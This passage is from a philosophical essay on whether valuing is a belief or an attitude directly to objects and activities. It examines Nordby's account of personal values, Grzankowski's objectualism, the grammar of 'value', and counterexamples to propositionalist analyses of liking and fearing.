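# Valuing and Believing: Values as Attitudes to Objects and Activities, and What It Means to Attribute Them

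## The claim that values are not beliefs

To value something is to care about it as worth having, doing or protecting. People value friends, gardens, honest dealing and the trade their parents followed. Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state valuing is. Some hold that it is fundamentally a belief, or at least an attitude to some claim about the world. Others hold that it is an attitude directly to the thing or activity valued, not to a claim about it. The answer affects what must be true for someone to have a certain value, and whether other people can argue her out of it as they might a factual mistake.

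Suppose Ana lives in a small town. She believes that small towns are safe, and she also values living in one. Both statements describe Ana's mind and mention small towns, but they have different structures.

The statement about her belief contains a that-clause, "that small towns are safe", which expresses a proposition, something that is true or false. A proposition's truth conditions are what must be the case for it to be true; here, small towns must be safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who might have said "La terra si muove" where an English speaker says "The earth moves". The two speakers believe the same thing because their sentences express the same proposition, with the same truth conditions. A propositional attitude is a mental state whose object is a proposition. Believing is the standard example, and others include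 hoping that it will rain and suspecting that the shop has closed. On the classical view, which the encyclopedia traces to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, each of these attitudes is a relation between a person and a proposition.

The statement about what Ana values has no that-clause. Its verb is followed by "living in a small town", which names an activity, and an activity is neither true nor false. If the grammar is a good guide, valuing is an objectual attitude, a mental state whose object is a thing, a person or an activity. Liking Sally is another example. In *Not All Attitudes Are Propositional!*, Grzankowski finds the object of an attitude by asking what the person believes, likes or fears. He separates this from the question of what the attitude is about. Someone who believes that grass is green has a belief about grass, but what she believes is that grass is green. Similarly,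 Ana's belief and her valuing are both about small towns, but only the belief plainly has a proposition as its object.

Propositionalism is the view that all attitudes are attitudes to propositions or depend wholly on such attitudes. Its rival, objectualism, holds that some attitudes have other objects and do not reduce to attitudes to propositions. The claim that values are not beliefs does not necessarily imply objectualism, though it may sound as if it does, because much less follows from not being a belief than one might expect.

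### Nordby's three senses of "value"

In *Values, Cultural Identity and Communication* (2008), Halvor Nordby defends a sharp distinction between values and beliefs. Nordby, a Norwegian philosopher who writes about communication in health care and between cultures, has a partly practical motive. He thinks dialogue fails when one side treats the other's values as beliefs in need of correction. He applies the distinction to only one of the three recognised uses of "value" that he finds in ordinary language.

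In one sense of the word, a value is a property that people ascribe to actions. Someone who says that it is good to give money to charity ascribes goodness to giving. Some ascriptions are not ethical. A goalkeeper's save, for example, is excellent by the rules and aims of football. Ethical ascriptions rest on more or less general beliefs about how people should act. If Ana says that her neighbour did well to clear the snow from her path, she states a belief about his action.

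The word "value" can also mean a general concept that a person believes in, such as justice, democracy, fairness or equality. People who believe in such a value usually think it sets a norm for everyone. Nordby says he can hardly imagine how someone in his own position could be justified in thinking democracy unimportant. He holds that knowing what values a person has in this sense is the same as knowing what beliefs she has.

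That leaves what he calls personal values: the activities a person appreciates and the way she wants to live. He likes to ski in winter, for example, but accepts that others do not and has no wish to make his liking a standard for them. In his terms, people *believe in* equality but *esteem* their personal values. He describes personal values as attitudes to "ways of living", a phrase he connects with Wittgenstein's "forms of life". Ana's valuing of small-town life is clearly a personal value in this sense.

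Nordby argues that personal values differ in kind from beliefs partly because a person need not think that others should share her values, whereas anyone who holds a belief must think that those who contradict it are mistaken. But Nordby grants that some personal values seem valid for other people too, such as his appreciation of living in a democracy. Some beliefs also make no demand on how others live. If Ana believes that small towns suit her, her belief is true or false, but it implies nothing about where her brother should live. So the lack of a standard for everyone does not distinguish valuing from believing.

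A link with action does not distinguish valuing from believing either. Nordby says that personal values relate directly to what people do or would like to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to theories that define desire by the actions it prompts. The objection is that judging something good can dispose a person to the same actions, although John McDowell, T. M. Scanlon and others regard desiring and judging good as very different. The same difficulty arises for valuing. If Ana turns down a job in the capital, her refusal is consistent with both an attachment to small-town life and a belief that such a life is good.

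Nordby therefore relies on two further observations in place of a full defence. First, when people ascribe beliefs, they mean to ascribe states that are true or false, but when they ascribe personal values, they seem to relate a person directly to what she esteems. Second, he holds that an analysis of mental states should capture the assumptions people make about those states in everyday talk, and that anyone who rejects an analysis that does so bears the burden of proof. He quotes the philosopher Tyler Burge's remark that ordinary usage is "not sacred" if there are good reasons for revising it, but he expects the critic to supply those reasons.

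This principle is respectable, and Grzankowski's discussion supports it better than Nordby's does. Many philosophers accept that belief is a relation to a proposition because talk of belief explains what people do, and because treating belief as a relation makes sense of certain inferences. If Ana believes that small towns are safe, it follows that there is something Ana believes. Grzankowski points out that reports of loving, fearing and liking support similar inferences and explanations. From "Sally loves Nelson Mandela" it follows that there is something Sally loves, and a person's fear of snakes helps to predict that he will avoid a snake pit. His examples do not include valuing, but the same pattern applies to it. If Ana values living in a small town, there is something she values. Philosophers who rely on the form of belief reports therefore need a reason not to treat reports of valuing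 the same way.

However, the presumption covers only what everyday usage supports, and Nordby's conclusion goes further. He says that a personal value involves no representation of the world at all, and that to ascribe one is to ascribe a direct relation between a person and her environment. Everyday usage is little evidence either way about these claims. Suppose Ana has to spend a year in the capital for work. She still values living in a small town, and her friends would readily say so, though there is no small town in her present environment. She presumably thinks about the life she is missing, and thinking about it seems to be a way of representing it.

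Nordby also infers that personal values, unlike beliefs, cannot be shared. He reasons that two people share a belief by having the same representation of the world, and that personal values are not relations to representations. But the relational form of value ascriptions is evidence against this inference. Grzankowski notes that if Sally fears snakes and Sam likes them, then Sally fears what Sam likes. By the same reasoning, Ana and her neighbour can value the same thing. Later in the same article, Nordby himself describes a native group as acting on "shared personal values", which is the more natural thing to say.

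### "Objects and activities"

Nordby cites R. Jay Wallace for the claim that people value things and not ideas. Wallace wrote the introduction to Joseph Raz's *The Practice of Value* (2003), which contains lectures Raz gave at Berkeley in 2001, comments by Christine Korsgaard, Robert Pippin and Bernard Williams, and Raz's reply. Nordby quotes Wallace as saying that people value "objects and activities... things that are profoundly shaped by social practices". The contrast with "ideas we believe in" is Nordby's own gloss and not part of the quotation.

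The difference matters because the lectures that Wallace introduces, Raz's *The Practice of Value* (2001), address another problem, which is how values can depend on what people do without being relative to each society. Raz argues that some values exist only if social practices sustain them or once did. The forms of excellence in opera, for example, arose along with the practice of singing, attending, teaching and discussing it. This thesis is about the things that have value and how they come to have it, and it leaves open what sort of mental state a person is in when she values them. Raz even includes belief in his definition of a sustaining practice, since participants must act out of an openly avowed belief that acting as they do is worthwhile. They may hold this belief and still misunderstand the value in question.

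Wallace's phrase therefore gives Nordby a plausible description of what people value. Living in a small town is an activity, and neighbours, local trades and shared habits shape it deeply. But the phrase does not show that the attitude to such an activity involves no belief.

### What can be true or false

When someone says that Ana values living in a small town, the word "true" can apply to three different things, and people arguing about values often switch between them.

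A statement that attributes a value to someone can have truth conditions even if the state it reports has none. If Ana's brother says that she values living in a small town, he says something true or false. It would be false if she merely put up with the place because her job was there. Other people can look for evidence, and Ana may be able to correct them. This is all consistent with Nordby's position. In an earlier article about paramedics and their patients, *Interactive and face-to-face communication* (2006), Nordby makes the parallel point that the sentence "I am in pain" is true or false but is distinct from the pain it reports.

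Nordby denies that Ana's valuing is itself true or false in the way her belief about safety is, and everyday speech supports him. If small towns turn out to be dangerous, people will say that Ana's belief was false. If they think little of small-town life, they may call her attachment to it misguided or sentimental, but not false. A defender of the belief view can reply that this is a quirk of vocabulary, and that "misguided" here just means that she falsely believes such a life to be good. But the defender must still show that the valuing and the belief are the same state, which the choice of adjective cannot establish.

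Raz's lectures bear directly on the further question of whether living in a small town is in fact valuable. On his account, some values require a sustaining practice, but the practice is never sufficient, so a whole population can keep up a practice around something worthless, or even evil, that it takes to be good. He also writes of "false values", by which he means concepts that nothing could fall under because there is no such value for anything to have. The falsity concerns what is valuable and does not make anyone's attachment a false state.

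If Ana's valuing is neither true nor false, it does not follow that there is nothing to get wrong about what is worth valuing. She might be devoted to something worthless. Nor does it follow that her valuing of small-town life is true if such a life really is valuable. The belief that it is valuable would then be true, but her valuing might only be fitting or well placed.

A personal value is neither true nor false, but evidence can still affect it. Nordby allows that one can influence a value indirectly, by showing someone that it rests on unjustified beliefs. Suppose Ana values living in a small town partly because she believes small towns are safe, and then reads convincing figures to the contrary. She will have to give up the belief, but her attachment may either weaken or persist because she finds that safety mattered less to her than the neighbours and the river. Either outcome makes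 sense, which is some reason to think the belief and the valuing are distinct, even when one supports the other.

### From "not a belief" to "not propositional"

Even if Nordby is right so far and Ana's valuing is not a belief, it could still have a proposition as its object, as a desire can.

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief has a mind-to-world direction because it is supposed to match how things are, and if it does not, the belief is at fault. A desire has a world-to-mind direction because the world is supposed to come to match it. Suppose Ana wants her town to keep its school. If the council closes the school, her desire is unsatisfied, but it is not false, and she has made no mistake. Yet the object of her desire, that the town keeps its school, is a proposition she could also have believed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy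 classifies desiring, wishing and hoping as propositional attitudes, alongside believing, suspecting and expecting.

The details of this picture are open to dispute. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, argue against the common assumption that anyone who wants a proposition to be true has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the situations where the proposition is true. Their example is Millie, who wants to drink milk. Drinking spoiled milk would make it true that she drinks milk, but it wouldn't satisfy any desire she has. Ana's case could be similar, since a small town emptied of people by a flood would hardly give her what she wants. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, include the world-to-mind direction among the assumptions about desire that they invite readers to question. These objections concern what it takes to satisfy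 a desire, and they don't imply that desires are true or false.

It is also unclear whether valuing has the direction of fit of a desire. Ana already lives where she wants to live, and her valuing need not move her to change anything. In a passage that Grzankowski quotes, John Searle allowed that some mental states have no direction of fit, though he suggested that even these contain a belief or a desire. Valuing may be one of these states. The comparison with desire still shows that the inference fails, because desire is a clear case of an attitude that has a proposition as its object but is neither true nor false.

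Nordby must therefore show that personal values are not true or false, which separates them from beliefs, and that their objects are not propositions, which would also separate them from desires *that* something be the case. The 2008 article argues mainly for the first claim. Nordby states the second explicitly in the 2006 article and gives a grammatical reason for it, which is that it makes no sense to say "S values that p" with a true or false proposition in place of "p". One can say that Ana believes that snow is white but not, he holds, that she *values* that snow is white.

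Nordby's own treatment of general values fits poorly with this. "Ana believes in democracy" has no that-clause and, on its face, relates her to democracy, just as "Ana values living in a small town" relates her to a way of living. Nordby nevertheless counts believing in democracy as holding beliefs, presumably because one can spell it out with that-clauses, such as that people should choose their rulers or that every vote should count equally. If one can paraphrase "believes in" this way, he needs to explain why one cannot do the same for "values".

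He also groups personal values with pains and visual impressions, as "non-conceptual subjective states". This hides the most important possibility here, that valuing is an attitude to an object. Burge, on whom Nordby relies throughout, distinguished thoughts, which people report with that-clauses, from pains, which have no special connection to truth or falsity. But in a passage that Grzankowski also quotes, Burge mentioned and set aside reports such as "Al worships Buicks", which lack a that-clause but share important features with reports of thought. Ana's valuing is far more like Al's worship than like a headache, because it is directed at something and one can ask her what she values and why.

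Propositionalists claim to be able to explain cases like Al's. In *Attitudes de dicto and de se* (1979), David Lewis described the consensus among philosophers of his day that the objects of attitudes are all propositions, and that their apparent variety "might be an illusion" produced by elliptical ways of speaking. Lewis then proposed a different uniform object of his own. On the consensus view, "Ana values living in a small town" could be shorthand for something like "Ana wants it to be the case that she lives in a small town, and is glad that she does". Neither wanting nor being glad is the same as believing, so Nordby could accept this paraphrase and still say that values are not beliefs, but he could no longer say that their objects are not propositions.

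## What the grammar of "values living in a small town" shows

Nordby objects that "S values that p" makes no sense. His objection is about complements, the phrases that follow a verb and complete its meaning. English verbs differ in the complements they take.

| Verb | That-clause | Infinitive | Noun phrase | Gerund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe | believes that small towns are safe | believes small towns to be safe | believes the rumour | no |
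| want | not in ordinary English | wants to live in a small town | wants a garden | rarely ("the fence wants painting") |
| enjoy | rarely | no | enjoys the quiet | enjoys living in a small town |
| value | sometimes | no | values honesty | values living in a small town |

"Value" behaves much like "enjoy", which takes gerunds but not infinitives (Oxford University Press, 2019). The row for "want" poses a difficulty for Nordby. Few English speakers would say "Ana wants that the town keeps its school", yet that desire is a standard example of an attitude whose object is a proposition. German speakers do use a that-clause here ("Ana will, dass..."), but that is no reason to think wanting is a different kind of state for them. So even if "value" never took a that-clause, the object of valuing might still be a proposition.

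### "I value that you are honest with me"

"Value" sometimes takes a that-clause. "I value that you are honest with me" is a little stiff, and many speakers would prefer "I value your honesty", but it makes sense. It also seems to take for granted that you are honest with me.

Linguists call verbs with this feature factive. Kiparsky and Kiparsky's classic study *Fact* (1970) compares "I regret that it is raining" with "I suppose that it is raining". Only a speaker who uses the first presupposes that it is raining. Unlike an assertion, a presupposition survives when the speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question. Someone who says "I don't regret that it is raining" still takes the rain for granted.

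"Value" is not on the Kiparskys' lists, but it passes most of their tests for factive verbs. Someone who asks "Do you value that she is honest with you?" assumes that she is. Like "regret" and unlike "suppose", "value" can also take "the fact that she is honest" or "her being honest" in place of the that-clause. It cannot take the infinitive construction that the Kiparskys find only with non-factive verbs, so we can say "I suppose her to be honest" but not "I value her to be honest".

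This better explains Nordby's example. "Ana values that snow is white" sounds odd because it is hard to see why the colour of snow would matter to her. The sentence sounds better if she photographs winter landscapes for a living. But taking a that-clause does not make valuing a kind of belief, because Ana can falsely believe that her neighbour is honest with her, whereas "she values that he is honest with her, but he isn't" sounds contradictory.

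The Kiparskys also propose that a that-clause after a factive verb is a shortened form of "the fact that...". If so, "value" has a noun phrase as its object even here, and what the speaker values is a fact. That would fit Nordby's view only if facts are something other than true propositions, which philosophers dispute. Schueler (2016) argues in *Factivity and Complement-Types* that the presupposition comes from the complement clause, not the verb. On that view, "value" could carry a presupposition with one complement and lack it with another, which seems to be how it behaves with gerunds.

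### The relational argument

A more general argument from grammar starts with the inference from "John believes that grass is green" to "There is something John believes". If believing is a relation B between John (j) and the proposition that grass is green (p), the inference has the simple form B(j, p), therefore ∃x B(j, x). The relational view also explains how Mary can believe what John merely hopes, since both are related to the same proposition. A rival view, on which John just has the undivided property of believing-that-grass-is-green, has trouble with both inferences because it leaves no separate item for John and Mary to have in common.

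Grzankowski identifies three assumptions behind this reasoning: true ascriptions are a good guide to the attitudes, belief ascriptions are relational in form, and the that-clause stands for a proposition. Together they lead to the conclusion that belief is a relation to a proposition. But "Sally loves Nelson Mandela" is just as relational, with a name in place of the that-clause. By the same reasoning, Sally's love is a relation to Mandela.

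Valuing also supports more complex inferences of this kind. If Ana values everything her mother valued, and her mother valued living in a small town, then Ana values it too. Another pattern of inference helps to identify the object of valuing. Grzankowski notes in *A Relational Theory of Non-Propositional Attitudes* that if Steve thinks that summer will never end, and it is implausible that summer will never end, then Steve thinks something implausible. Similarly, if Ana values living in a small town, and living in a small town is cheap, then Ana values something cheap. Since an activity can be cheap but a proposition cannot, anyone who takes the object of her valuing to be a proposition has to explain why this inference seems valid.

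The argument does not show that Ana's relation to this activity is direct. Loving and fearing have two features that philosophers treat as marks of intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about things. One is that the attitude depends on how the person thinks of its object. Someone can fear Twain without fearing Clemens, though they are the same man. Grzankowski (2016), in *Attitudes Towards Objects*, illustrates why psychology needs this distinction. If Lex fears Superman and believes that Clark Kent is at the newspaper office, he has no reason to keep away from the office, although Kent is Superman. Similarly, Ana may value living in the town by the river but not living in the town her grandfather cheated, if she doesn't know that they are the same town.

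The other mark is that the object need not exist. People like Sherlock Holmes, and a child can be afraid of Pegasus. A devout person may value the protection of a saint who never lived. It is hard to see how valuing could have either mark if it didn't involve representing what the person values.

### Who does the living

In "Ana values living in a small town", the gerund "living" has no subject of its own, but people naturally take Ana to be the one who lives there. In "Ana values her brother's living nearby", the gerund has its own subject, "her brother's".

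In *Formal Semantics and the Grammar of Predication*, Chierchia (1985) considers whether infinitives and gerunds are full clauses or only verb phrases, and whether they stand for propositions or properties. Of the four possible combinations, he adopts the view that they are verb phrases and stand for properties. Attributing a property to a subject yields a proposition. "Ana lives in a small town" expresses a proposition, while "living in a small town" stands for a property and does not specify who lives there. People can also talk about a property without attributing it to anyone, as in Chierchia's example "Wearing black ties is a passing fad". To allow for this, he adapts an idea of Frege's and pairs each property with an individual that represents it, so that a gerund can occur where a name would.

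If the gerund has no subject even in its meaning, something else must explain why Ana is the one who lives in the town. Chierchia describes two strategies for "John wishes to leave". The first uses a rule of interpretation to supply John as the person leaving, which in effect restores a proposition. In the second, which Chierchia has defended elsewhere, John's role follows from the meaning of "wish", because he leaves in any situation where he has what he wishes. The second strategy seems better suited to "value", because the person who values an activity is not always the one doing it. "Ana values telling children the truth" could mean that she cares about doing it herself or about people doing it.

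Lewis defends a similar view with a different argument in *Attitudes de dicto and de se*. He treats wanting to visit Swindon as a relation to a property that the person wants to have. His argument uses two gods who know every proposition true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which he is. Both want their world to be exactly as it is. If one of them also came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more, but not the truth of any further proposition, since the world would be the same whichever god he was.

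Suppose Ana loses her memory and reads a file about a woman called Ana, not realising that it is about her. She may value living in a small town and not care whether the woman in the file lives in one. So what she values is better described as a property she would have herself than as the proposition that Ana lives in a small town.

Lewis calls believing "self-ascribing" a property, which can mislead when applied to values. If Ana values living in a small town but lives in the city, she does not ascribe to herself the property of living in a small town, because she knows she lacks it. Believing, wanting and valuing would have to be three different relations to the same property, and the gerund does not show how valuing differs from the other two.

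### Whether Ana already lives there

"Ana enjoys living in a small town" implies that she does live in one, so adding "though she never has" would be a contradiction. "Ana would value living in a small town" suggests that she does not. "Ana values living in a small town" leaves open whether she does, perhaps because gerunds have two uses. Kiparsky and Kiparsky distinguish gerunds that stand for facts from gerunds that refer to actions or events. Gerunds of the first kind can be in the past tense ("I regret having agreed") or have their own subject ("I don't mind your saying so"). Those of the second kind can do neither. One can say "He avoided getting caught" but not "He avoided having got caught".

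"Value" seems to allow both. "Ana values having lived in a small town" concerns a fact about her past. "Ana values living in a small town" can mean that she is attached to the fact that she lives in one, which presupposes that she does. It can also mean that she cares about that way of living, and then it makes sense to add "so she is looking for a house in one". English speakers would probably judge the three verbs roughly as follows.

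| Ana's situation | "values living in a small town" | "enjoys living in a small town" | "would value living in a small town" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lives in one and cares about it | true | usually true | misleading, since she already does |
| She lives in a city and longs for a small town | true of the activity | false | acceptable |
| She lives in one and is unmoved by it | false | false | false |
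| She has never tried it but would love it | doubtful | false | true |

Ana lives in a small town in the first and third situations, but she values living in one only in the first. In the second, she lives elsewhere and still values living in a small town. So living in a small town is neither enough for valuing it nor necessary. In the third situation she may still judge a small town a good place to live, but judging something good without caring about it raises separate questions.

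The fourth situation is doubtful because it covers two sorts of person. In one version, Ana has never thought about small towns, but if she moved to one she would soon love it. She is disposed to come to value living in one, so "would value" describes her more accurately than "values". In the other version, she has read about small towns since childhood, follows the news from one of them and is saving up to move there. Many speakers would accept that this Ana already values living in a small town. She has no more experience of it than the first Ana, but she has a present attitude to that way of living.

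### What Ana stands in a relation to

This second version is the hardest case for Nordby's view that a personal value is a direct relation to the environment. He presumably wants to count this Ana as having the value, since he includes what people would like to do. But her environment is a city, and until she moves, she has no small-town life to stand in a relation to.

Ana can value living in a small town without there being any particular town that she values living in. *Non-Propositional Attitudes* (Grzankowski 2013) discusses a similar example from Quine, who distinguished two readings of "I want a sloop". The speaker may have a certain sloop in mind, or any sloop may do. One suggestion is that Ana stands in a relation to the small towns that exist elsewhere, but on the second kind of reading it is unclear which towns those would be. And if a reservoir flooded every small town in the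 country overnight and she had not heard the news, she would value living in a small town as much as she did the day before.

Nordby could reply that Ana stands in a relation to the way of living itself, which she can value whether or not she lives that way. He comes close to this when he describes personal values as relations to the ways people wish to live. This view is better, but it gives up the relation to her environment. It also makes it harder to deny that valuing involves representation, since something about Ana's state of mind must determine that she values this way of living and not life on a farm.

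The difficulty resembles a puzzle that A. N. Prior raised. Fearing Sally seems to be a relation to Sally if she exists, and cannot be one if she doesn't, yet it seems to be the same kind of state in either case. At least one of these claims must be false. In *A Relational Theory of Non-Propositional Attitudes*, Grzankowski still treats fearing Sally as a relation, but to something other than Sally. The object of an attitude, in his technical sense, must show which thing the attitude represents and must be available even when that thing does not exist. He argues that properties meet both conditions. Whereas a proposition is true if things are a certain way, a property is true *of* things. The property of being Pegasus would be true only of Pegasus, and on the account Grzankowski prefers, it exists although nothing has it. A person who fears Pegasus is related to that property.

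His examples mostly concern people and animals, but he expects the view to extend to attitudes to kinds and attributes, such as liking the colour blue. In Ana's case, the property would be that of being a certain way of living, and it would be true of small-town life. On Lewis's and Chierchia's accounts, the property is living in a small town, which is true of the people who live in one. Both properties exist whether Ana lives in a town or a city, so his view and theirs can both treat her attitude as the same state before and after she moves.

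An obvious objection is that nobody loves a property. Sally fears Mary, who is a person, and Ana is attached to a life among neighbours, not to an abstract entity. Grzankowski replies that the theory does not imply otherwise. On the standard theory, Sally's desire that Mary sing relates her to a proposition. The proposition characterises what her desire represents, but it is not what she desires. Similarly, Sally's fear is a state that plays the role of fear in her mental life, and the property of being Mary characterises it because her fear represents Mary, whom the property is true of.

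The reply meets the objection, but it also makes the theory less informative. If the property only specifies what Ana's state represents, then valuing a way of living differs from merely thinking about it only in the "role" the state plays, which the theory leaves open. The theory also gives Nordby only part of what he wants. Grzankowski agrees that some attitudes are not true or false. It seems out of place to ask when Bill's love for Sally is accurate or satisfied, and the same goes for Ana's valuing, although one can ask whether she lives in the way she values. But on his account these attitudes still represent things. In *Attitudes Towards Objects* he compares them to names such as "Mandela", which is neither true nor false but stands for someone. Nordby moves too quickly from the claim that personal values are not true or false to the claim that they do not represent anything.

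### How far grammar can settle the matter

Grzankowski changed his view while trying to explain much the same sentences, such as "John fears Sally", which shows how much room grammar leaves for different theories. His survey *Non-Propositional Attitudes* concluded that there is strictly no such thing as "the liking relation". On that view, to like something is to stand in some other relation, which has no everyday name, to a representation of it. At the time he took seriously the objection that nobody fears a property, but he later came to think that the property theory could answer it.

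The formal tools are flexible too. Zimmermann (2020), in *Propositionalisms*, asks how attitudes to objects, understood as relations to properties, differ from the attitudes to properties that Lewis described. He considers some answers but finds each obscure, accidental or unhelpful. He notes that even "x likes chocolate" can be recast as an attitude to what x would express by saying "I am chocolate", if one introduces an artificial kind of liking to fit. We learn nothing about people who like chocolate from this recasting.

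Complements are an uneven guide to meaning. "I plan to enter the primary" and "I plan on entering the primary", a pair from Kiparsky and Kiparsky, report the same plan. The second has a gerund only because it follows a preposition. "Know" presupposes that its clause is true, but it can't take the gerunds that other factive verbs allow. The Kiparskys were describing Carol Kiparsky's own, rather restrictive, English. They report that for the linguist Archibald Hill factive and non-factive verbs behaved alike in most respects, though the attitude he called regret was presumably much the same as hers.

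The inferences are better evidence than the choice of complement. Any account of valuing has to explain why two people can value the same thing, why it matters how they think of it, and why someone can value a life she has never led. Objectualism explains these facts fairly easily, but a propositionalist may be able to explain them by analysing the report in other terms. It would count against such an analysis if someone could have all the attitudes to propositions that it lists without valuing living in a small town, or could value living in one without having those attitudes.

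## Whether valuing can be restated as attitudes to propositions

Grzankowski looks for counterexamples to propositional analyses in liking and fearing. He distinguishes two versions of propositionalism, because an example that refutes the stronger version may not refute the weaker one.

According to the stronger version, propositionalism A, every attitude a person has to an object can be analysed as one or more attitudes that the same person has to propositions. If this is right, there is a true statement of the form "Ana values living in a small town if and only if she has these attitudes to these propositions".

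Propositionalism B holds only that a person's attitudes to objects supervene on her attitudes to propositions, meaning that the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. For example, two newspaper photographs with exactly the same arrangement of dots cannot differ in whether they show a face, even if nobody can define "shows a face" in terms of dots. According to B, two women who shared all their beliefs, desires, hopes and other attitudes to propositions would also like, fear and value the same things. Only the women's own attitudes count, so a difference between their ancestors' beliefs would be irrelevant. Grzankowski finds B, or something close to it, in the work of George Bealer and Mark Sainsbury. Anything that A could analyse would also supervene, so a counterexample to B also refutes A.

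### Why philosophers wanted propositions

Propositions make it easy to see how mental states combine in practical reasoning. Suppose Ana wants it to be the case that she lives in a small town, and believes that she will live in one if she takes a job at the mill. The same proposition, that she lives in a small town, occurs in both states, and together they give her a reason to take the job. If the object of her desire were a town, its connection with her belief would be less obvious. Lewis worried that a theory with several kinds of object would obscure such logical relations.

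Theories of motivation rely on propositions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) surveys theories that all treat desire as an attitude to a proposition, p, but differ over what that attitude is. On one, to desire p is to be disposed to act so as to bring about p. On others, it is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that p, to believe that p is good, or to use representations of p to drive a kind of unconscious learning from reward.

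Logic gave another reason to restate attitudes to objects as attitudes to propositions. In the first-order logic that Quine used, a phrase such as "a garden" cannot be the object of a verb, because a quantifier must apply to a whole sentence. If Ana has a particular garden in mind, we can write "∃x (x is a garden and Ana wants x)". If any garden will do, the quantifier has to come after "wants", but "Ana wants (∃x (x is a garden))" means only that she wants there to be a garden somewhere. Quine's solution was to add a verb, as in "Ana wants (∃x (x is a garden and Ana has x))", which turns a desire for a garden into a desire that she have one. *Non-Propositional Attitudes* points out that many semanticists now use richer formal languages in which "a garden" can combine with "wants" directly, so logic no longer requires the extra verb.

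Liefke (2024), in *Intensionality and Propositionalism*, adds that propositionalists need fewer kinds of entity and fewer meanings per verb. They can give "imagine" the same meaning in "imagine a unicorn" and "imagine that a unicorn is cantering", and can explain why anyone who does the second also does the first. These are reasons to hope that propositionalism is true, but they don't show that it can account for a particular attitude.

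### Liking Sally

Grzankowski's main example against propositionalism A is Tom, who likes Sally. An analysis might start from something pleasant about her:

S likes Sally if and only if S likes that Sally is nice.

But Tom is a masochist who regards Sally's niceness as an obstacle in their relationship. He likes her and does not like that she is nice. An obvious repair is to drop the particular quality:

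S likes y if and only if there is some quality F such that S likes that y is F.

This is too generous. Obama liked that Osama bin Laden was dead, but he did not like bin Laden. A further repair specifies the kind of quality while leaving its details open:

S likes y if and only if S likes that y causes S pleasure in some way or other.

However, people like dogs that tear up the house and give them no pleasure, and someone can like that a masseuse makes his back feel better without liking the masseuse. Grzankowski also objects that any repair of this form would misidentify what is liked. If John likes Sally, the object of his liking is Sally. If he likes that Sally is pretty, it does not follow that he likes Sally, because what he likes is a state of affairs that involves her.

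The philosophers in this debate mostly do not discuss valuing, but the counterexamples carry over to it easily. Ana may value living in a small town even though she thinks the quiet is the worst thing about it. A property developer may value that small-town life is out of fashion, because this keeps land cheap, without valuing small-town life at all. And Ana may go on valuing small-town life through a winter of nursing sick neighbours that gives her no pleasure.

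A propositionalist will do better to use other attitudes, such as wanting to live in a small town and being glad to, but this also fails as it stands. If an aunt's will pays Ana an allowance for as long as she lives in a small town, Ana may want to live in one, and be glad that she does, only because of the money. The propositionalist could require that she want it for no further purpose. But a woman who grew up in a town that treated her badly may long to be back there, for no further purpose, and feel glad when she returns. She may still deny that she values that life, and many people would believe her.

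### Fearing snakes

Grzankowski's first argument against propositionalism B uses similar examples. Jones, an experienced snake charmer, may believe that snakes are dangerous without fearing them. Bad therapy may have convinced him that snakes scare him, when he would not react to one at all. He may want to be far from all snakes because he thinks they tend to explode, and he may fear a bite because fang marks would spoil his chances in a swimsuit competition. Jones could have all these attitudes without fearing snakes.

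These examples are less damaging to B than to A. Supervenience requires only that everything Jones believes, wants and hopes, taken together, determine whether he fears snakes. This can be true even if no short list of those attitudes is enough for fear. A man who thinks that snakes explode has many beliefs and wants that an ordinary fearful person lacks.

The other argument avoids this difficulty because it compares whole minds. It starts from an experiment that S. M. Smith published in 1977 on the great kiskadee, a bird that eats small reptiles and shares its range with a deadly coral snake. Smith took six young birds from their covered nests just after their eyes had opened, raised them in captivity, and showed them wooden dowels painted with rings or stripes of various colours and widths. The birds gave intense alarm calls only at the dowels with the coral snake's ring pattern, and since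 they had never encountered a snake, their fear appeared to be innate.

Grzankowski then imagines two populations of thinking creatures on similar planets. One evolved among deadly snakes and has an innate fear of them, and the other did not. Two pairs of identical twins, one from each population, grow up in exactly the same surroundings. All four say that snakes aren't dangerous, and all four would like to see one. When an experimenter shows a snake to Aaron, from the first population, and Benson, from the second, only Aaron panics. Their respective twins, Adam and Barry, never see a snake. It seems reasonable to conclude that Adam fears snakes and Barry does not, yet they appear to believe, want and hope for all the same things. If so, fearing does not supervene on attitudes to propositions.

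Someone might object that Adam would be afraid if he imagined a snake. Grzankowski answers that people can calmly imagine a ski jump and then panic at the top of a real one, and that in any case the twins might have no imagination. He also denies that fearing snakes partly consists in wanting to be away from them. "I fear them" is a good explanation of why someone wants to be away from snakes, and it would not be if the wanting were part of the fear.

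Adam may already fear snakes, or he may only be disposed to start fearing them when he meets one. The second kind of description is much more natural for valuing, as it was for the Ana who had never thought about small towns. Two sisters who differed only in what they would come to love would not yet differ in what they value. So Grzankowski's case may refute B as a claim about all attitudes but leave open whether valuing supervenes on beliefs and desires.

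### Liking chocolate and wanting to philosophise

Michelle Montague, in *Against Propositionalism* (2007), concentrates on liking, which she regards as the fundamental favourable attitude. She accepts that beliefs have propositions as their objects and does not directly dispute that desires do too, but she thinks every desire rests on some liking. People just like chocolate, Marmite, a smell, a colour or a picture in a museum. Liking chocolate need not be short for liking to have chocolate, since liking chocolate explains why someone likes having it. If Montague is right, propositional desires are not fundamental, because they depend on attitudes to things.

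Talbot Brewer goes further and claims that even desires to do something are not desires that something be the case. His argument concerns what he calls dialectical activities, such as friendship, conversation and philosophy. A person cannot fully grasp the value of such an activity at the outset and comes to understand it by taking part. In a passage from *The Retrieval of Ethics* quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, Brewer writes that the desire to philosophise is the state someone is in when she feels the pull of philosophy's ideals, not a desire that one philosophises. This state will usually lead her to bring it about that she philosophises, but Brewer thinks the object of her desire is the activity, and that to treat the result as what she desires is to mistake the desire's "proper expression for its object".

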